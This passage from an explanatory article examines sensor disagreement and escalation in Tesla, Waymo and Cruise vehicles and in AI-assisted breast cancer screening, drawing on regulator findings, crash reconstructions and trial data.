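Later in 2021, more Tesla owners began to complain of what many called phantom braking, in which their cars braked on open roads for no visible reason. The Washington Post counted at least 107 complaints from November to January (about 36 a month), compared with 34 in the previous 22 months (about 1.5 a month), according to TechYes' *Tesla phantom braking nhtsa complaints investigation*.

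The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into unexpected braking in 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars in February 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) reports 354 complaints over nine months. By May the total had reached 758, according to a letter from NHTSA (2022) to Tesla.

NHTSA closed the case in June 2026 without requiring Tesla to act. Its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counted about 25,900 incidents, most of them from Tesla's records, and no collisions. Cars at highway speed typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows across the road. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

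The timing gives some support to the idea that removing radar caused the problem, since NHTSA found that some patterns in Tesla's data matched the change to cameras alone in mid-2021. The mechanism is also plausible. A shadow can look like an obstacle to a camera, but it does not reflect radar, so software that required both sensors to agree would probably have ignored it.

But the complaint figures can't establish the cause. The 22-month "before" period includes roughly the first five months of production without radar, and the jump came only after that. Complaints also rose around a recall, press coverage and the opening of the investigation, all of which may have prompted owners to report older incidents. The counts aren't adjusted for how far the cars drove. Radar also causes false alarms, for example from harmless metal objects, so cars with radar might have generated complaints too.

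In February and March 2022, Tesla released software updates aimed at unexpected braking, and complaints declined even though the company had not brought back radar. This suggests that a car does not need radar to avoid most unexpected braking. However, software can reduce braking by requiring stronger evidence of an obstacle before the car brakes. That makes the car more likely to miss a real obstacle, and complaints about needless braking would not reveal this added risk.

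### Early, middle and late fusion

Musk's question assumes that each sensor produces a finished answer. Whether it does depends on the stage at which the software fuses the data.

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detection software, which outputs a list of objects. Another program then matches and merges the lists. If the lidar list contains a pedestrian 30 metres ahead and the camera list does not, the program can register the conflict and slow the car. BMW's vote and Mobileye's two subsystems keep conflicts visible this way. But each list leaves out weak evidence. A few faint laser returns and a blurred shape in the image might each fall below their own detection threshold, although together they would be convincing.

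Early fusion keeps that evidence by feeding raw or lightly processed data from all sensors into one neural network. For example, the software can add colour from the camera image to each point the lidar measures. The network learns from labelled examples how much to rely on each signal, and it outputs a single list of objects.

Middle fusion gives each sensor its own encoder, a network that turns raw data into features (arrays of numbers that describe the scene). A shared network combines the features before identifying any objects.

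With early or middle fusion, the system doesn't have to choose between sensors, but the car may also lose the warning that a disagreement would give. If the lidar data suggest a pedestrian and the camera data do not, the network still produces one answer with one confidence score. A low score might mean that the sensors conflict, or only that the object is far away or half hidden. Designers can still detect the conflict by attaching a separate detector to each encoder and comparing the results, but this requires more computing.

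The network may also get little practice at resolving conflicts, as in the artificial learning problem that Mobileye's founders described.

### What happens when one sensor degrades

Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur whom Electrek quotes, replied to Musk that every sensor has some error and that fusing their readings produces a better estimate than any one sensor can. He said the issue is not a choice between two sensors.

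This is true if the software knows how large each sensor's errors are. Suppose a camera and a radar both measure the distance to the car in front, with independent errors that each have a standard deviation of 1 metre. Glare then raises the camera's standard deviation to 5 metres. The table gives the standard deviation of the error for each way of using the two sensors.

| | Both sensors healthy | Camera in glare |
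|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1.00 m | 5.00 m |
| Radar alone | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| Equal weights | 0.71 m | 2.55 m |
| Weights adjusted to the errors | 0.71 m | 0.98 m |

With fixed weights, the degraded camera makes the fused estimate two and a half times worse than radar alone, as Musk's argument implies. If the software detects the glare and cuts the camera's weight to about 4%, the fused estimate is still slightly better than radar alone.

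Adding a weak channel can also have mixed effects. In Baidu's road tests, adding weak satellite signals to position estimates slightly raised the typical error but reduced the largest error. The reduction in the largest error probably matters more for safety.

### Waymo's answer

Waymo's executives argue that their sensors do different jobs. At a conference in August 2025, Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard engineering, showed a video in which lidar detected people about to step into the road before the cameras did. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) quotes him calling lidar and radar "an additional safety net" that gives the car enough data in all conditions.

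Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in a talk that the sensors are "not backups to each other" (Electrek, *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla's camera-only self-driving falls short*, August 2026). Cameras provide detail and colour, lidar measures shape, and radar measures speed and works through fog and rain. Each type of sensor has its own encoder, and the software fuses the encoders' outputs into a single view of the surroundings, an approach called middle fusion.

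Dolgov accepted that cameras may be enough to match human drivers or to build a driver-assistance product. But CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* quotes him as saying that, for a car that is much safer than human drivers, "weak sensing" makes safety improvements level off too early. He showed a Phoenix dust storm in which the camera recorded almost nothing while the lidar clearly detected a pedestrian at the roadside.

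In that storm, the camera's failure to detect the pedestrian hardly counts as disagreement, because a camera is not expected to see through dust. A channel's failure to detect an object is evidence that the object is absent only if the channel would probably have detected it. The same reasoning can help software choose between sensors. Suppose glare affects one case in twenty, and the camera channel errs in 10% of those cases and 0.5% of the rest, while the radar channel errs in 5% of cases with or without glare. The camera alone is wrong in about 0.98% of cases. Using the radar in glare and the camera otherwise reduces this to about 0.73%, even though the radar is less accurate overall.

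Waymo's descriptions are not entirely consistent. A safety net sounds much like a backup, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the combined view "redundant". One of Dolgov's examples also fits the ordinary meaning of a backup, because a car with a branch stuck on one sensor used its other sensors to drive back to the depot.

Two sensors that can do the same job can check each other, so a disagreement between them can warn of an error. When only lidar can detect a pedestrian in a dust storm, the camera can't confirm the detection or expose a false alarm. Complementary sensors therefore let a car drive in more conditions, but they provide less cross-checking in the hardest ones.

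Waymo adds a different check at a later stage. It says a separate AI-based system compares every path the driving software proposes with physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if the path risks a collision. This system resembles Mobileye's Guardian and has the same weakness if it shares the driving software's blind spots. Waymo does not say whether the system detects objects for itself.

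### Waymo on the freeway

Musk also wrote that sensor contention is why Waymo's cars "can't drive on highways". Waymo did not yet offer freeway rides to the public in August 2025, but Electrek reported that Waymo had for years been testing driverless cars with employees on freeways in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

Waymo later opened freeway rides to the public in those three areas and in Miami and Austin, then stopped them twice in 2026. The first pause began in May, after several cars drove into freeway sections closed for construction. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the restart in July.

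On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from the state's freeways. Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides everywhere the same day but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

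Musk's claim was therefore wrong about what the cars could do, although Waymo's freeway service has had serious problems since. The department's stated reasons involve roadworks and a police operation, and do not suggest that sensors contradicted each other. Waymo also uses stored maps as an input, so a map that showed a closed lane as open could in principle have contributed, but a car with only cameras would also have to recognise a closure.

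Musk had a stronger case when he wrote that rain, snow and dust scatter lidar's light. But he overstated the problem when he claimed that Waymo's cars stop working in any heavy precipitation. Electrek pointed to video of one driving itself in heavy rain. Tesla's own robotaxi terms warn that bad weather may limit the service.

### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

A car with only cameras has no other sensor to contradict them, so it has to recognise from the images alone when the cameras have become unreliable. When Tesla began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system to do this. Human drivers also rely on vision, but they usually slow down when the sun blinds them. A camera-only car can do the same if its software notices the problem.

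NHTSA has been investigating since October 2024 whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires constant human supervision, detects when visibility is poor. The investigation began with four crashes in such conditions, including one that killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. By March 2026 the count was nine crashes, one death and one injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

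NHTSA found that, in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an update to its detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the Arizona death to NHTSA. Tesla itself concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

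The regulator upgraded the case in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically comes before a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

These findings are the best evidence against Musk's position, because they concern the conditions in which a second sensor should be most useful. If radar had detected a vehicle ahead while the cameras showed none, the disagreement could have been a sign that the cameras were failing. Several cameras facing the same low sun are less useful as a check on one another, because the glare affects them all.

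The findings do not prove that radar would have prevented the crashes. Radar software can miss stationary vehicles, and NHTSA gives no crash rate for similar cars with radar. Nine crashes is also a small number for such a large fleet, although NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

Miller also cites, as evidence of the limits of vision, a fatal crash in Florida in March 2019 in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit the side of a white truck. Tesla was still fitting radar to its cars then, so the crash is weak evidence about driving on cameras alone. If anything, it suggests that a second sensor is of little use when the software doesn't act on it.

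### Why crash rates do not isolate the sensors

Waymo's published safety record is much stronger than Tesla's. Electrek reports that across 220 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than expected for human drivers. That figure comes from Waymo, but an independent study also found a lower crash rate. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the study's results as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

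Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. In July 2026 the company reported more than 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). At the crash rate in the independent study, human drivers would average about 1.5 crashes over 380,000 miles, and would have none about one time in five. Tesla's cars could therefore have this record while driving no better than a person, even if "notable" covered every crash that the study counted.

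Later reports were less favourable. Loynds (2026) reported in November, in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, that Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, had crashed eight times in its first two months of service. That count can't be compared with other crash rates without the distance driven and the severity of the crashes. Federal records also list three more fatal crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was reported as engaged, but Hill and Parkinson (2026) point out in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redactions limit what the public can learn from them.

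Even complete figures would compare whole systems, not just their sensors. Waymo uses detailed maps, chooses where it operates and drives without a person at the wheel. Most of Tesla's miles come from customers who choose where to use FSD, supervise it and may prevent some crashes by taking over.

Crash rates also vary by location. Robotaxis crash less often in Phoenix than in other major US cities, according to Archer (2026), in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*. The type of road can shift the figures too. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, notes that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. If crashes were three times as frequent per mile off highways, this shift alone would raise the overall crash rate by 7%.

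Thirumalai made a similar point when Mathews asked him about camera-only cars. He said nobody could compare Waymo statistically with another system because the companies do not publish comparable safety measures.

To test the sensors themselves, engineers could train one version of the software with radar and one without, keep everything else the same, and run both on the same recorded drives, including drives in fog and glare. Tesla was well placed to do this in 2021, when it had many cars with radar on the road. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) requested Tesla's tests in poor visibility from before and after the change, any comparisons between configurations, and the records behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

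## Two San Francisco incidents in which robotaxis' caution did harm

In two San Francisco incidents, robotaxis did harm by taking precautions that their designers had prepared for difficult situations, whereas Uber's test car in Tempe had earlier done too little when its software ran into trouble. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged an injured pedestrian along the road while pulling over after a collision. In December 2025, many of Waymo's cars stopped to wait for advice during a power cut, and some blocked traffic and emergency crews.

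### How the Cruise car misjudged its collision

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, the Cruise car was crossing Market Street with nobody on board. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of it against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane when a Nissan with a human driver hit her in the next lane at about 22 mph. The impact threw her back in front of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. The Nissan's driver fled.

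The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash at Cruise's request, and its partly redacted report is in Cruise's filing to California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so the car misjudged the collision while everything was working normally.

The software had tracked the pedestrian since well before she stepped into the road. After the Nissan hit her, it recognised her only intermittently, and it last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the second impact. It began to brake and steer away a moment later because it had detected something in front of the car.

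A collision detection system then had to estimate how serious the impact was, based partly on what kind of object the car had hit and on which side. Classifying the object caused no problem, because the system treated everything other than a vehicle as it would a pedestrian. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, the object's label determined the prediction.

The system recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit the pedestrian. It determined the side of the impact from where the tracking software had last placed her. That software relied on lidar, and just before impact the lidar sensors' view of her was largely blocked. They could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the system placed her beside the car.

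The software would have made an emergency stop if it had registered a frontal impact. It wrongly registered a side impact, which triggered a milder response: pulling over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its stored map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The car would probably have stayed where it was if either error had not occurred.

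### Twenty feet, and what ended them

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the pedestrian; the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her and the anti-lock brakes activate |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 3.8 | Traction control activates because her body is resisting the car's motion |
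| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels makes the software abandon the manoeuvre |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop |

The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

The car stopped because of a disagreement between channels. The left rear wheel's rotation had drifted out of step with that of the other three, and once the accumulated difference was large enough, the software entered a "degraded state", Cruise's term for driving with a known malfunction. Exponent describes the result as an immediate stop. Koopman points out that Cruise's definition of the state calls for slowing gradually, which fits the three seconds the car took to stop.

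The software never determined that a person was under the car. It treated the mismatch as a mechanical problem, and stopping happened to be the right response in either case.

### The conflicts that went unused

Several other signals were inconsistent with a side impact. A quarter of a second before the collision, the software had braked for something directly ahead. The anti-lock brakes and traction control activated within four seconds of the impact. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

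Together, these signals made the recorded side impact doubtful, though none would have been conclusive alone. Anti-lock brakes also activate on a slippery road, and an object can be ahead of a car at one moment and beside it the next. In the published parts of its report, Exponent describes no step that compared the collision system's conclusion with the camera, the wheels or the earlier reason for braking. The wheel mismatch was the only conflict that changed what the car did, and it did so four seconds after the pullover began.

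Koopman argues that the software also had enough recent information to keep the car stopped, since it had tracked a pedestrian close by, lost her and then registered a collision. In Koopman's view, the car should not have moved again without at least an override from Cruise's remote assistance centre, where contractors in Arizona helped cars in difficulty. The car did contact the centre, and the contractors had its video and audio within five seconds of the impact, but Cruise had not made the car wait for their answer, and by then it was already pulling over.

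Pulling over after a collision is a reasonable rule. A car stopped in a live lane may cause another crash, and San Francisco officials had complained for months about robotaxis that stopped in traffic. Most drivers would move aside after a scrape with another vehicle. But Exponent concluded that an alert human driver who felt this impact would not have driven on without investigating. By the cost rule for caution, even a 5% chance that someone lay under the car would have justified staying put if dragging her did more than twenty times as much harm as blocking a lane for a few minutes.

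The pullover was safe only if the software was right about where the pedestrian was, and it had just lost track of her. A fallback has to be safe in any state the system may be in, including those it has failed to recognise. The final stop met this condition because it was appropriate whether the problem was a faulty wheel or a trapped person.

It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that braking when she landed in the lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have avoided contact, but that a reasonable human driver would probably not have reacted in time. Koopman is more critical because, nearly five seconds before the car hit her, its software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but checked them only for conflicts with the car's own path.

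### The recall

Cruise's staff also failed to combine what they knew. According to later interview notes, one of the remote contractors saw the pedestrian on the car's hood and heard bumps, and another saw the car pulling over. There is no indication that Cruise spoke to them about this until an internal review more than a week later. Shortly after midnight on the night of the crash, Cruise's communications staff drafted a statement that the car had stopped completely immediately after the impact.

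By the next morning Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging, but they did not point it out in their first meetings with regulators. They relied on a video of the crash, and internet problems may have kept some officials from seeing it properly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles on 7 November. NHTSA quotes the company as saying that, after some collisions, the car might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary", for example when it had hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. According to *Cruise Llc*, a copy of the federal recall summary, the remedy was a software update, which Cruise sent over the air to the test cars that still had human supervisors. It promised to repair the driverless cars before they returned to service.

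A software update can change how a car responds to a collision, but it cannot extend the lidar's view to the ground next to the bumper. Staying put is therefore the better default whenever the software cannot locate the person.

### Waiting at dark traffic lights

Waymo's cars stayed put on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. However, a car sometimes requests a "confirmation check" from Waymo's remote assistance staff before it crosses. The outage caused a spike in these requests, which led to a backlog.

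In a filing to the state's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) describes the check as a way to verify that it is safe and appropriate to proceed. The company does not attribute the requests to conflict between sensors. The cars were escalating a case their software was uncertain about, whether or not any channels disagreed. A system that escalates disagreements would face the same problem, because people would also have to answer its requests.

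According to the filing, signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and answers took longer. Some cars stood at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it in most of the city the next day.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest somebody retrieved it. Waymo cautions that heavy traffic and other causes account for some of the stops. The figure counts stops, an average of about two per car, though KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported it as more than 1,500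 stalled robotaxis.

A few cars stopped in the wrong places can do a lot of harm, although most crossings evidently went well. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the 7,000 crossings would have involved no long stop.

### What the city recorded

The city's fullest account is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written also on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments. The agency identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a stopped Waymo car blocked its way. Firefighters had to move another car that was in the way at the burning substation, and a third blocked a fire engine's route to a different fire. One public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

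Dispatchers at the city's emergency call centre phoned Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The hotline was supposed to help when a car was stuck, but the same event overloaded both it and remote assistance, a common-cause failure of two escalation routes.

SFMTA warns that its records are not designed to measure the effect of driverless cars, and that this effect is hard to separate from that of the outage itself. It also believes that busy staff left many incidents unrecorded. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city found at least four such incidents. Still, the delayed ambulance makes it hard to accept Waymo's position that the outage raised no safety issue for the regulator to address in that proceeding.

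### How a backlog grows

A simple example shows why the trouble came on so quickly. Suppose 30 staff each take 20 seconds per request. (These are not Waymo's figures.) Each person clears three requests a minute, so together they clear 90. If 120 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 30 a minute and reaches 300 after ten minutes. A car that sends a request at that point waits

300 / 90 ≈ 3.3 minutes

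before anyone looks at it. The table shows the wait at different rates.

| Requests per minute | Growth of backlog per minute | Wait after 10 minutes | Wait after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | None | Almost none | Almost none |
| 120 | 30 | 3 min 20 s | 10 min |
| 180 | 90 | 10 min | 30 min |

The staff have a third of their time free at 60 requests a minute, but at 120 they fall further behind every minute, so the wait keeps growing. From the sixth minute on, new requests wait more than two minutes, which is long enough to count as a stoppage under California's definition.

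On an ordinary day, a team of 30 would seem more than large enough. If each car in a fleet of 3,000 sends a request about once every 50 minutes, independently of the others, the team receives 60 requests a minute on average, and more than 90 in fewer than one minute in 8,000. This calculation assumes that the cars run into difficulty independently, as BMW's calculation does for its sensors. A blackout puts hundreds of cars in front of dark signals at once, and averages from ordinary days don't show how often that happens. Escalation therefore fails when one event makes many units request help at the same time. People who review alarms about AI agents have limited time too.

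The backlog would eventually stop growing, because a waiting car sends no further requests. If requests are proportional to the number of moving cars, growth stops when a quarter of the fleet is waiting, because the other three-quarters send 90 requests a minute, as many as the staff can answer. An operator who watched only the length of the queue might conclude that the situation had stabilised, even though a quarter of the cars were stopped at intersections.

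Smith observes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a legal commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others. This can create new work, because clearing the jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

### How many people answer

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. If each request took 20 seconds, the agents could answer one from every vehicle about every 14 minutes.

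Whether that is enough depends on how often cars send requests. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, is based on letters to seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla. All seven refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene.

The agents give advice but do not drive the cars, and Waymo says the driving software can use or reject that advice. This protects against some bad advice but not all. Markey's office cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

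### Waymo's changes

Waymo told the regulator in January 2026 that it had made two main changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context so they send fewer requests.

The alert addresses the period of about 55 minutes between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. The regional marking is probably the more valuable change, because it removes the cause of the backlog. One person's judgement that the power is out in a district can replace hundreds of separate answers. In the example, halving the requests from 120 to 60 a minute would eliminate the backlog, whereas answering all 120 would take ten more people, trained and on duty before the outage.

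It also means that more cars cross dark intersections without a human check. Waymo says it introduced the checks out of caution in its early deployment and is now adapting them to a larger fleet. The 7,000 crossings give this change limited support. Even if none of them led to a crash, we could conclude from the count alone, with 95% confidence, only that the crash rate was below about one in 2,300, and that rate would include crossings that staff had confirmed.

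At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives apologised and said the company had improved its staffing for major incidents. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that they also described a new system for prioritising problems but would not say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. According to KQED, they did not commit to feeding the fire department's "avoid the area" notices directly into Waymo's software. Since July 2026, a state law has required companies to let first responders reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds.

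### Whether the cars or the company failed

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout did not appear to involve a software failure in the cars. He called it an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing assistance at once. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

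Suspending service earlier would have helped, but it would not have cleared the streets at once. SFMTA received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped offering rides, probably because the cars still had to drive through the same dark intersections to park or return to their depots.

Smith puts more of the responsibility on what each car does while it waits. He wants the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard for stopped cars. He says a car that simply pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not arguably belongs at Level 3, not Level 4, which requires the car to reach a safe state without a person's help. Smith wrote the main part of his commentary before Waymo had explained the backlog, and he also considered other possible causes, either that the outage had cut the cars' wireless connections or that the cars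 had rejected the advice they received. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out cellular networks, although Waymo's filing mentions only the volume of requests.

Both explanations have merit, but Smith's suggests a more robust solution. Better management depends on the company noticing each new kind of emergency in time, and a car that can wait safely gives it longer to do so. Waymo's fixes for blackouts do little in other emergencies, which have since occurred. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor asked for statewide standards after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company paused service in the city again in November, when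 several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

A time limit on waiting could reduce the harm. A car that has waited 30 seconds at a dark signal for an answer from remote staff could treat the signal as a four-way stop, as its designers intended, or turn off the road and park if the intersection looks too chaotic. No time limit would be safe after a collision like Cruise's, because the car must not move until somebody has checked for a person underneath. Remote staff should therefore answer requests from cars that have been in collisions first, however many others are waiting at traffic lights.

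## Breast screening when AI and radiologist disagree

Breast screening programmes routinely escalate disagreements. They can do this more easily than Waymo could during the San Francisco blackout, because there is time to get another opinion on a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast). In many cases, biopsies and years of follow-up also show which reader was right.

### How double reading works

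Most organised programmes in Europe have two radiologists read each mammogram, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (2026). Under the usual Swedish procedure, if neither finds anything suspicious, the woman receives a normal result. If either flags the examination, two radiologists discuss the images and decide whether to recall her for more imaging. These are not always the two who first read it. If they still suspect cancer after the extra imaging, she has a biopsy.

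The first stage is a one-out-of-two vote. The second stage, which British centres call arbitration, is meant to remove the vote's false alarms without dismissing the cancers it detected.

The two readings are not always independent. At Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, the second reader can see the first reader's decision, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*.

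### The ScreenTrustCAD trial

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that added an AI program as a third reader at Capio Sankt Göran, another Stockholm hospital. Between April 2021 and June 2022, two radiologists and the program read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing each other's results. The program, made by Lunit, scored each examination and flagged those above a preset threshold. If any of the three readers flagged an examination, two radiologists held a consensus discussion, in which they could see the program's score and the areas it had outlined.

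Because all three read every mammogram, the researchers could work out which women would have reached the discussion under each of four strategies. This paired design avoids comparing different groups of women.

| Readers | Flagged | Recalled | Biopsies | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 386 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 403 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 349 | 246 |
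| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 414 | 269 |

The trial's main test was whether one radiologist and the program would find at least 85% as many cancers as two radiologists. The radiologist and program found 104% as many (95% confidence interval 100% to 109%). They also raised 21% more flags, but the consensus discussion dismissed so many of these that recalls fell by 4%.

Screening with all three readers found 19 cancers that both radiologists had missed, and the program had marked the right place in each case. This required 1,898 more discussions and led to 87 more recalls, or about 100 more discussions for each extra cancer found.

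The result for AI alone is less certain than it looks, because a radiologist had also flagged many of those 3,162 cases, and the consensus readers recalled women flagged by both far more often. A hospital that relied on AI alone would not have the radiologists' flags, so it might find fewer than 246 cancers.

### Flags from one side only

A later analysis of nearly the same women, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025), sorted the flagged examinations by who had flagged them.

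| Flagged by | Examinations | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34 |

In the first two rows, only one of the three readers flagged the examination. The consensus readers recalled women three times as often when the flag came from a radiologist as when it came from the program, but women recalled after a flag from the program were more than six times as likely to have cancer. The pattern is similar where two readers flagged the examination. If the hospital had ignored every flag that came only from radiologists, it would have avoided 605 unnecessary recalls and missed 18 cancers.

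Based on the counts, the two radiologists disagreed about 4.5% of women, and the program disagreed with a radiologist about 6.8%, averaged over the two radiologists.

### Distrust or invisible signs

Dembrower and colleagues take the figures as a sign that radiologists rely less on a program's flag than on a colleague's. Their 2023 paper had already suggested that consensus readers lean towards dismissal when they know two colleagues saw nothing. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* also reports the researchers' alternative explanation, that the program may flag signs less obvious to a radiologist.

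The recall figures don't show whether the consensus readers distrusted the program, because readers who treated both sources alike could produce the same pattern. Suppose the readers recall every woman whose chance of cancer they put above 2%. If the program's flags are a few likely cancers and many obvious false alarms, the readers will recall few of those women and find cancer in many of the ones they recall. If the radiologists' flags are mostly doubtful cases with a 3% chance of cancer, the readers will recall many women and find cancer in few. Proving distrust would require knowing how many cancers were among the 1,800 AI-only flags that the consensus readers dismissed.

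In Germany, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added a different program to double reading for 15,356 women. Their totals imply that the consensus meeting recalled 149 of the 861 women whom only the program had flagged (17%) and found 10 cancers. This is 1.2 cancers per 100 AI-only flags, compared with 1.0 in Stockholm, although the German readers recalled nearly four times as large a share of these women. Recalling more women therefore did not obviously uncover many more cancers, but the comparison is rough because the programs and populations differed and the numbers are small.

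Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested how telling radiologists the source of a first reading affects their review of it. Four radiologists reviewed first readings of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Whether each first reading came from a program or a radiologist was random, as was whether the reviewer knew the source. Reviewers corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when they knew the source and 13.6% when they did not. With the correctness of the first reading held constant, their odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high when the reading came from the program, mainly because they rejected its false alarms.

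The reviewers also dismissed 13 correct flags from the program and none from the radiologists. They knew that the flag came from AI in only seven of these 13 cases, so knowing the source is unlikely to explain the dismissals. Most of the cancers were small or subtle, so the reviewers may not have been able to see what the program had flagged.

### Replacing the second reader in Britain

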